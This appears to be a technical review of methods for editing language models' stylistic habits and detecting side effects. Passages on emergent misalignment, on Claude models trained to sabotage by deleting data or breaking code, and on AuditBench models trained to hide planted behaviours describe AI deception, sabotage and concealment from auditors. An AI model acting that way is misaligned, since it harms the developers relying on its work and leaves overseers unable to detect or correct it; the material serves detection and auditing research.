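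*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) helps show what goes wrong, using simple reasoning questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If a model's activations for the days lie around a ring, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the middle, where no day's activations lie. Steering in a straight line led to outputs far from those the model normally produces, while steering along the curve the activations form changed the output smoothly from one answer to the next.

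Suppressing a habit can change unrelated behaviour even when activations keep their normal length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared two methods that preserve this length but rotate the activations by different amounts, and one damaged the text more than the other.

Whatever the cause, damage tends to grow with the strength of an edit. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined 11 measures of side effects in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally increased as the target concept became more prominent in the text. No steering method offered a clearly better trade-off between the two than asking for the concept in a prompt.

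*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) found a similar limit for writing style. It adjusted a model's next-token scores (logits) to favour the word sequences of *Don Quixote*, news or scientific papers, and used perplexity to measure how well the results fitted each style, with lower values meaning a better fit. Only the weakest reported setting for *Don Quixote* helped, lowering perplexity by 24.7%. For news and scientific papers, every setting raised perplexity, by between 10 and 100 times. A style edit can therefore be too strong even to produce the style, but because the experiment changed logits, it can't confirm the explanation based on activations.

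Researchers also measured the text produced with the wordiness vectors and Boggia's adapter, but did not check whether the activations had left their normal region. That part of the explanation is therefore inferred from other behaviour. A developer could test it by reducing the strength of the edit. Spillover caused mainly by linear overlap should shrink roughly in proportion to the edit, while damage from leaving the normal region should shrink much faster.

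### Narrow training and general character

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour far outside those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. When a user said she'd had enough of her husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The fine-tuning set was tiny compared with the models' original training data.

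The controls suggest that the implied purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself. Models trained on secure code did not become harmful, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for an educational purpose. In the original data, the answers imply a writer who deceives people, and the model seems to generalise to other things such a writer would say.

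Later studies found evidence for this account inside the models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features linked to the assistant's identity. Steering single features made ordinary models give harmful answers up to 62% of the time, and brought harmful models back almost to normal. They traced the features to stories about villains in a collection of pretraining text. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make a model harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on the same content did.

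*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of such directions before any fine-tuning. Blocking them in the activations throughout training cut the share of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking them in the weight updates instead left the share at 26.6%, and editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency either. Developers may therefore find a shift in character harder to subtract after fine-tuning than a single trait.

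*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the persona explanation, arguing that researchers are anthropomorphising ordinary generalisation between similar data. The results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) fit either view. The harmful behaviour was uneven across questions, and fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test questions in overlapping ways.

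### Could a harmless style edit change a model's character?

Harmless training examples can also have this effect. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other subjects. The model then gave misaligned answers to the questions from the original experiment 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes led to notably fewer misaligned answers, and the pattern held when the training answers were longer or expressed the preference less forcefully. Qwen 2.5 32B gave similar results.

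This is the closest the research on emergent misalignment comes to studying style, but Woodruff's models learned to state odd preferences, not to write differently. A reader of the research note also asked whether the models had become harmful or had only learned to say unpopular things, since the two often coincide.

A filter for harmful examples would not have caught these answers. Models can combine individually harmless clues into a much broader character, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who co-wrote the insecure-code study.

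The effect of a style edit on unrelated behaviour probably depends on what kind of writer the new examples imply. Ordinary prose without "not X, but Y" suggests a plain writer, which a model has no obvious reason to connect with deception. Models in the cold-style control answered factual questions about as well as before or better, which supports this. Errors introduced when rewriting the examples could be a greater risk. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned, so a developer should check that removing a construction hasn't made the training answers false.

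Milder changes of character are more likely than emergent misalignment. When Sun and colleagues subtracted personality vectors, their models gave disclaimers about having no feelings, and mentions of goblins in OpenAI's models spread well beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged them. Training on whole answers also gives a model more information about the implied writer than FTPO does, since a preference for "Nadia" over "Elara" is weak evidence of anyone's character. None of these studies trained a model to drop a stylistic habit and then tested it for emergent misalignment, so the risk from harmless style edits is inferred from other kinds of training.

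## How are side effects found after an edit?

A developer can use a forecast like Ong and colleagues' to choose what to check first, but still has to test the edited model. Some tests take minutes and cover a few fixed abilities. Others can reveal changes nobody expected, but they require more computation and their results are harder to interpret.

### Capability benchmarks

The easiest test to run is a capability benchmark such as MMLU or GSM8K. The questions have known answers, so a program can mark the edited model's responses and compare its score with the original model's.

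Benchmarks detect serious damage to the abilities they cover. In Perin and colleagues' tests, GSM8K scores showed that Qwen had lost its ability to do arithmetic. But neither GSM8K nor MMLU measures tone, honesty or willingness to refuse, and most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their MMLU scores while making more factual errors.

In a more extreme example, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). These models did not differ significantly from two benign versions on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The benchmark questions were unrelated to Anthropic's work, and the models mostly behaved normally outside that work.

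### Comparing next-token probabilities

In a paired comparison, a developer gives the original and edited models the same prompts, chosen to be unrelated to the habit. Comparing next-token probabilities avoids the chance differences that appear between finished answers, even two from the same model. The developer feeds a fixed text to both models and records the probability that each gives to every possible next token. Apart from rounding, any difference must come from the edit.

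The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence summarises the difference at one position. If the original model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the edited model gives it $q_i$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The bridge opened in 1932."

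| Token | Original model | Edited model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| The | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.139 |
| Traffic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, the contributions add up to 0.097. Swapping the two models gives 0.109, so a developer has to use the same order throughout. Averaging over thousands of positions gives one number for how much the edit changed the model's predictions on unrelated text.

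The average divergence doesn't measure whether the changes matter. Starting a sentence with "The" instead of "It" is harmless. But if an edit doubles the probability that the model begins its reply to a dangerous request by complying, from 1% to 2%, and refusing is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.003, about a thirtieth of the figure for the harmless change. The edit's intended effect also raises the average wherever the habit would have appeared, so a developer should count those positions separately.

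Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used KL divergence to find out how two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differed. They divided the divergence at each position by the sum of the two models' entropies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{D_{\text{KL}}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

The score favours positions where both models make confident but different predictions. At the highest-scoring positions, each model wrote 20 short continuations, and another language model described the differences.

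The differences were mostly in formatting, such as whether equations opened with one dollar sign or two, and whether the text used heading marks or bold. The score may partly explain this, because models often assign very high probability to their formatting choices. The method would probably work well for finding a new punctuation habit after an edit, but in this test it revealed nothing about more general behaviour.

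### Batteries of behavioural tests

A battery of tests directly measures behaviours such as flattering the user, admitting uncertainty or refusing harmful requests. The developer collects answers from the original and edited models, then has people or a language model score them.

Rare behaviours need a lot of answers. Suppose the original model gives harmful advice in 1% of its answers and the edited model does so in 2%. The number of answers needed from each model is approximately

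$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on how strict the test is, and $z_\beta$ on its power, the chance of detecting a change that is really there. The usual 5% threshold for a two-sided test gives $z_\alpha = 1.96$, and 80% power gives $z_\beta = 0.84$. Then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

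Testing more behaviours also produces more false alarms. A developer who tests 67 behaviours at a 5% threshold should expect about three false alarms even if the edit changed nothing. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 67, or about 0.00075. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.37 and the required sample to about 5,200 answers per model.

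| Change in rate | Answers per model, one behaviour | Answers per model, 67 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5,200 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 640 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 8,700 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 440 |

The same answers can be used to check for every behaviour, as long as the prompts give each behaviour a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues used six sets of prompts for this reason. The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. Ten answers to one prompt tend to be similar, so they provide less information than one answer to each of ten different prompts.

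Ong and colleagues needed fewer answers per behaviour because they scored each one on a scale instead of as present or absent. For each pair of behaviours, they tested whether the average effect across 96 prompts differed from zero. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

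It accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. The method is designed to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the reported side effects. It is less strict than dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which is designed to avoid even one false alarm.

This design could detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points on the four-point scale. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the results correlated at 0.73 to 0.86. But the design could miss a change in a rare behaviour. If an edit moved an extra 1% of answers from the lowest score to the highest, the average would rise by only 0.03. The correction also accounts only for chance, so it doesn't help if the judge's scores are wrong.

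The format of the questions can also hide side effects. Some tests measure whether a model agrees with a statement by comparing the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) used such a test on a version of Llama 3 8B whose weights they had edited to change ten facts. The scores hardly changed, but when the same model wrote longer answers, it brought up unrelated politics and more often defended harm or deception.

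### Searching for changes nobody listed

Pope and colleagues found that drift with a method that needs no list of behaviours:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and have both models answer them.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give the description to a second language model, along with new answers from the same group. Without knowing which model wrote an answer, the judge scores how well it fits the description of one or the other.
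4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from one model scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Pope and colleagues measured the hit rate by instructing a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in art or a belief in Buddhism. They did this for 36 traits, testing each with prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one description identified the trait, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. The rate varied from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a view the model rarely expressed even when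 instructed to. A language model judged which descriptions matched the trait, and its judgments agreed with those of two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

An instruction to adopt a persona affects nearly every answer, so its effect is easier to detect than most side effects. Pope and colleagues also tested three models with altered weights. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, and the column headings give the number tested.

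| Change to the model | Persona statements (135) | Sentence completions (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts in the weights | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Training to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The zero result is encouraging because it shows that the method doesn't always find something. But the two models did differ, so this isn't a full test for false alarms. A stricter test would compare two sets of answers from the same model.

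Of the three, editing facts is the closest to subtracting a habit from the weights. One edit inserted the false claim that a man had died in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model then often mentioned Albania and the Soviet Union without reason, and described entertainers as political figures. A fixed set of tests would be unlikely to check for these changes.

The number of findings depends on the judge, however. For the edited facts, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with a Qwen judge but 14 with a Gemini judge. A description that passes can also be partly wrong, because it only has to help the judge tell the models apart, and many descriptions combine several differences in tone and content.

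Small and rare changes are hard to find this way. For the first description to pass, the AUC has to reach about

$$0.5 + \frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of answers judged. With 200 answers and $z_\alpha$ at 3.37, the minimum is 0.638. If a behaviour is either present or absent, its rate would have to change by about 28 percentage points to produce that AUC. The correction becomes more lenient once several descriptions pass, and the lowest AUC to pass in the test of edited facts was about 0.58, which corresponds to 16 points. A rise from 1% to 2% would give at most 0.505. It would probably not even lead to a description, because there is only a 33% chance that the behaviour appears at least once in 20 of the edited model's answers.

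The published settings are also better suited to finding changes in content than in style, because the prompt has the first language model concentrate on meaning more than style or formatting, and answers stop after 112 tokens. A developer checking whether a new habit has replaced the removed one would have to change the prompt and the length limit, or profile phrases as Paech and colleagues and Graphite did.

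#### The choice of prompts

Kempf and colleagues tested a similar method on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each description, they measured how often it applied to at least one of the two answers (frequency) and how often it then identified the right model (accuracy, where guessing would give 50%).

The first test used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly found that the model gave harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts (about 17), but it was accurate in all of them. The method also found that the model's answers were much shorter than the original's. A direct count confirmed this, with answers averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original.

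The second test used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user was a woman. The method missed this assumption, although it correctly reported other side effects of the training, such as repetition and shorter answers. The model made the assumption when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to trigger it. Even on those, fewer than 7% of answers showed it, about the same as for the original model.

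False alarms were more of a problem with the two Gemini versions, which differed from each other less than the fine-tuned models differed from their originals. The descriptions had an average accuracy of 63%, so many of them barely predicted which version had written an answer. Some were right. Kempf and colleagues confirmed one about tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the newer version's answers and 0.7% of the older version's.

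Ordinary prompts are a reasonable place to start, but a developer should add some that test rarer behaviours. After an edit to make a model less gushing, for example, these could include conversations with users who are upset or mistaken.

### Automated auditing agents

The methods above examine single answers, but some side effects appear only over a long conversation. An auditing agent is a language model that holds such conversations with the model under test. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. A developer writes a short seed instruction describing what to investigate, and Petri simulates a situation and talks to the model over several turns. A judge model then scores the conversation and passes the most worrying ones to people. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first trial with 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has used the tool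 to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Treutlein and colleagues used Petri to look for their three saboteurs among five models. They ran about 2,100 conversations on each model, then gave the results to a researcher who didn't know which models were which. He identified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model, although he noted some warning signs in the benign models.

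Petri's summary and average scores alone revealed only one of the three. The judge had almost always flagged the other two's sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores over thousands of conversations hid these cases. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A developer who checks an edited model only for changes in average scores could likewise miss serious but infrequent failures.

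The benign models also behaved worse than the public version of Sonnet 4.5, so comparing every model with that version would have made all five look suspicious. To find an edit's side effects, a developer should run the same seeds on the edited model and on the version from immediately before the edit.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and harder test. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

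The agent guessed the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. It did slightly worse with access to Petri's conversations, at 30.9%. The most useful addition was a tool that sent the model many varied fragments of text to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average across tools was 22.2% on the most difficult group of models.

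A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, so these figures don't reflect how many guesses were wrong. In practice, a developer would have to investigate all ten. But nobody trains an edited model to hide its side effects, and the developer can compare it with the original. Both differences should make accidental changes easier to find than the ones in AuditBench.

In one planted behaviour, the model's tone became much peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Petri did find some things that ordinary conversation missed. Its conversations raised the agent's detection of excessive deference to users from 17 of 64 runs to 41. But detection of a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 runs to 37, partly because agents followed Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for themselves.

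Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes situations such as sabotage, so a developer who has edited a model's style would need to write new ones. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios and makes it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. Bloom, a related open-source tool, generates behavioural tests from seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues note that its developers validated it on a small set of models with planted behaviours.

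### Comparing internal features

A side effect may be detectable inside the model even if it never appears in the test answers. The model's activations are hard to interpret directly because each number helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as mathematical notation or criticism of governments. A developer can then compare how often each feature is active before and after an edit. A crosscoder learns one list of features from the original and edited models together, which makes features used mainly by one model easier to spot.

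Kempf and colleagues compared an SAE-based method with the method that uses language models to describe differences. For the SAE-based method, they passed both models' answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and looked for features that were active more often in one set of answers than in the other. Both methods found the harmful financial advice and missed the assumption about the user's gender. In those two tests, both methods' descriptions averaged above 87% accuracy. On the Gemini versions, the SAE descriptions were 72% accurate, compared with 63% for the other method.

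The SAE descriptions tended to be more literal. The other method reported that the newer Gemini used tables, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. That may be more useful to someone looking for a new stylistic habit. But the SAE method missed that the Qwen model's answers were much shorter. And because a third model reads the finished text, this version can't reveal anything that the text doesn't contain.

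AuditBench applied the SAE to the altered model's own activations. This helped considerably with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it, after features related to AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. But tools that only varied the prompts reached 15 of 16 on the same model, and the SAE brought little benefit across all the models. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. On a model that cheated in programming tests, for example, it saw features for competitive programming but still asked generic questions.

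The agent saw only the altered model's features. Comparing activations before and after an edit may be more informative. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research in which an agent that made this kind of comparison inferred the subject of a model's fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

### Weight vectors as monitors

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, Fierro and Roger also tried to detect a change of character from the weights alone, without asking the model anything. They took the change in weights from a fine-tune, $\tau$, and measured how closely its direction matched a weight vector $w$ for a known trait:

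$$\cos(\tau, w) = \frac{\tau\cdot w}{|\tau|\,|w|}$$

For example, if a fine-tune changes two weights by (0.3, 0.4) and the vector for the trait is (0.5, 0), the similarity is 0.15 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. Real models produce much smaller values. Two random directions in a million dimensions typically have a similarity of about ±0.001, so even 0.05 would be far larger than expected by chance.

Fierro and Roger compared models fine-tuned on data known to cause emergent misalignment with models fine-tuned on control data. They built one "evil" vector from answers to personality questions and another from the misalignment data, then measured how similar each model's weight changes were to these vectors. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished the models trained on harmful data from the controls. They call this preliminary evidence. The method might reveal a harmful tendency that never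 appears in training or testing, which even 5,200 answers per model would not be enough to detect.

Nobody appears to have tried this on a stylistic habit, but it would be easy to do. Before subtracting a vector for the "not X, but Y" habit, a developer could compare it with vectors for sycophancy or deception built from the same original model. A negative similarity would be a warning sign, because subtracting the vector could then make the model more sycophantic or deceptive.

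The result would still be hard to act on because, as Fierro and Roger point out, it isn't clear what to do next with a single and perhaps unreliable number for how evil a model is. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, cosine similarity between steering vectors predicted side effects poorly, and the same may be true of weight vectors. The method covers only traits for which someone has already built a vector. It also ignores the size of the change, so an edit gets the same similarity at a strength of 0.1, where it may do nothing, as at a strength of 6, where it may ruin the model.

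## How can the damage be limited, and when is another method better?

A developer who finds a harmful side effect can lower the strength of the edit, but the habit then partly returns. Researchers have found several ways to reduce an edit's side effects without lowering its strength. Often, an instruction in the prompt reduces the habit without any edit.

### Penalising drift from the original model

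A developer can use the KL divergence to restrain an edit as well as to test it, by adding it to the loss during training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage of unrelated reference text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily drift is penalized. FTPO's non-target term restrains drift in a similar but narrower way.

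Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, use a cheaper approximation when they insert new facts into a model's weights. Before editing, they run 1,000 MMLU questions through the model and measure how sensitive its loss is to each weight. This gives every weight $i$ a Fisher value $F_i$. For small changes $\Delta_i$,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Suppose an edit works as long as the changes to two weights add up to 1, and the weights' Fisher values are 9 and 1. Changing each weight by 0.5 gives a drift of (9 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25) / 2 = 1.25. Changing the first, more sensitive weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.9 gives a drift of 0.45. By the same formula, halving the strength of a small edit cuts the drift to a quarter.

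In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, FisherEdit inserted facts about as reliably as AlphaEdit, its strongest competitor. FisherEdit scored a modest 0.3 to 2.4 points higher at leaving other facts unchanged.

The penalty protects only the abilities that the reference text uses. MMLU questions would be a poor reference text for a style edit, because some edits have ruined arithmetic while leaving MMLU scores intact. A better text would include ordinary conversations, refusals and several genres of prose. It should leave out passages containing the habit, because they would make the penalty work against the edit. Yang and colleagues tested only factual edits, so the method's benefit for style edits is unknown.

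### Edits that leave chosen inputs unchanged

*AlphaEdit* (2024) aims for a stricter guarantee. Part of a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, so an edit $\Delta$ changes the output for an input $x$ by $\Delta x$. If the columns of $K_0$ are the inputs worth protecting, the edit leaves them alone when $\Delta K_0 = 0$. Edits that satisfy this condition lie in the null space of $K_0$. AlphaEdit computes a projection matrix $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$ and applies $\Delta P$ instead of $\Delta$:

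$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If the one protected input is (0.6, 0.8) and the planned change to one row of $W$ is (2, 1), the matrix $P$ is the same as in the earlier projection example. It turns the change into (0.8, −0.6). The effect on the protected input is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. For the input (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the protected one, the effect is 1 with or without the projection. For the input (1, 0), which overlaps with the protected one, the effect falls from 2 to 0.8.

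This overlap could be a serious problem for style edits. "Not X, but Y" appears within ordinary prose, so the inputs that lead to it probably resemble the ones a developer wants to protect.

The guarantee is also weaker in practice. AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the protected inputs use it only a little, so some of the edit still reaches them. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured this leakage and found that it grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT, an older method without the projection. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample, so it doesn't account for inputs unlike those in the sample.

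Yang and colleagues found that, at AlphaEdit's default settings, the projection removed only a few dozen directions, and switching it off made little difference. Most of the protection came from a separate penalty on the size of the edit. When they made the projection remove more directions, the model kept more of its other facts but learned the new ones less well. The evidence therefore supports limiting the size of an edit more strongly than projecting it onto the null space.

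### Acting only when needed

An edit does less damage if it leaves most text unchanged. In Kasliwal and colleagues' tests, conditional steering added very few unwanted refusals on one model but many on a smaller one, so the method's success depends heavily on how well its condition identifies when to steer.

Newer methods vary the amount of steering more finely. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains a steering module to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations, with a different strength for each token. Its best versions compared well with other steering methods, especially among coherent outputs. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proposes steering only a short span of tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. Later tokens can still draw on the steered ones, as they would on an instruction.

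For a stylistic habit, an obvious condition is that the activation has gone above its normal range. Activation capping, from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), works on this principle. The researchers found a direction $v$ that separates a model's usual assistant character from other roles, and set a minimum $\tau$ along it:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(v\cdot h - \tau,\ 0)$$

An activation at or above $\tau$ stays the same, and a lower one rises to $\tau$. To limit a habit, a developer would need to replace min with max, which makes $\tau$ the maximum instead of the minimum.

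In the earlier steering example, the style's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and plain texts average 1.4 along it. Capping activations at 1.4 along this direction changes (4, 5), which measures 6.4, to (1, 1), the average for plain text. It leaves (1, −0.5), which measures only 0.2, unchanged. Capping therefore avoids the problems that fixed subtraction and partial projection had with activations like these.

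The researchers chose the threshold using 912,000 answers that models had given as themselves or in other roles. Setting it at the 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability. Capping had to cover several layers to have a useful effect: 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

They then gave the models 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful question. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence. They had picked the best settings using the same kinds of test, so the result may be slightly optimistic. The experiment also dealt with a model's character, and nobody appears to have tried capping on a habit of wording.

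A normal range for one kind of text may be wrong for another. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, examined Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. When the minimum was calibrated on English, the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages fell below it, so capping would have shifted that state even when nothing was wrong. They measured only the activations, so how much capping would change the text is unknown. A maximum calibrated on essays could similarly interfere with most of a speech, so a developer would have to check the threshold in every genre.

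### Better contrast data

Even when a developer matches the contrast texts for length, tone and topic, some pairs will be better than others. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) gives the better examples more weight.

They score each example with an influence function. This estimates how much extra training on the example would raise the model's preference for completions that express a concept, and gives less credit for changes that would disturb its other predictions. They standardise the scores $s_i$ within each layer and convert them to weights:

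$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the weights nearly equal, while a low one concentrates them on the most influential example.

Suppose three texts with a habit differ from plain text by (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 5), where the first number tracks the habit and the second tracks length. A plain average gives (3, 2). If the texts' scores are 1, 0 and −1 and $T$ is 1, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted average is (3, 0.7). The vector keeps all of the habit and loses about two thirds of the difference in length. This works only if poor examples like the third text get low scores.

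Dixon and colleagues added the weights to two existing methods, AcT and LinEAS. Both rescale and shift a model's activations so that the activations for toxic text resemble those for neutral text. AcT fits each layer separately, whereas LinEAS fits all layers jointly. A language model judged whether the steered models' continuations were toxic.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
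| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemma, LinEAS | 9.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemma, weighted LinEAS | 1.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma, AcT | 8.3% | 52.4% |
| Gemma, weighted AcT | 3.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, unsteered | 26.8% | 56.2% |
| Llama, LinEAS | 10.1% | 55.4% |
| Llama, weighted LinEAS | 5.2% | 55.4% |
| Llama, AcT | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama, weighted AcT | 17.7% | 27.6% |

Weighting made LinEAS more effective without lowering MMLU scores. With AcT, it lowered Gemma's score by nearly nine points and left Llama's little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Better data alone therefore doesn't make a steering method safe. Leaving the first and last layers unsteered weakened the effect but preserved more of the models' ability.

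The method is meant to identify what a text expresses "independent of its specific wording", so it could work for a gushing tone. It may work less well for a habit such as overusing "tapestry", because that habit is a matter of specific wording.

### Instructions, selection and rewriting

Boggia also tested three ways to reduce emphatic corrections in Italian without changing the weights. The first added one line to the prompt, telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. The second generated six drafts and kept the one with the fewest corrections for its length. The third rewrote the draft affirmatively in a second pass. The table gives corrections per 10,000 words.

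| Genre | Neutral prompt | With instruction | Single draft | Best of six | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 22.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 75.0 | 29.1 | 0 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 82.1 | 33.6 | 0 |

The instruction cut the construction by 72% in oratory, 70% in argument and 48% in promotional text. Choosing among six drafts cut it by about two thirds overall, and rewriting removed it completely.

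The samples were very small. The instruction test used 72 texts, with 12 per genre written with the instruction and 12 without, and the drop in promotional text could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The other two tests used only two prompts per genre and had no significance test. The figures were also noisy, since the rate for promotional text without modification was 32.3 in one experiment and 82.1 in the other.

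The instruction over-corrected two of the three Claude models and left the third well above the human rate. Sonnet and Opus, the two larger models, stopped using the construction entirely, while Haiku, the smallest, used it about half as often as before. If the three wrote similar amounts, Haiku's rate was still about 33 in oratory and 52 in argument, two to four times the human rates of 14 and 12. Boggia concludes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rates, but that conclusion relies on an average of these very different results.

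Selecting among drafts can also over-correct. Choosing the draft closest to the human rate, rather than the one with the fewest corrections, doesn't solve this for short texts. At 14 corrections per 10,000 words, a 300-word speech should contain 0.42 on average, so a draft with none is always closest. A program would have to keep a running count across speeches and allow a correction in roughly two out of five. Mozo Quesada and colleagues kept a similar count for characters' names.

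The instruction adds almost no computation, while rewriting takes roughly twice as much as writing a single draft, and writing six drafts takes about six times as much. All three are easy to undo, but Cho and colleagues found that even an instruction can have side effects.

### How prompting compares with fine-tuning and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on a much larger scale. They tried to make Gemma 2 2B and 9B work each of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary requests. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

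| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

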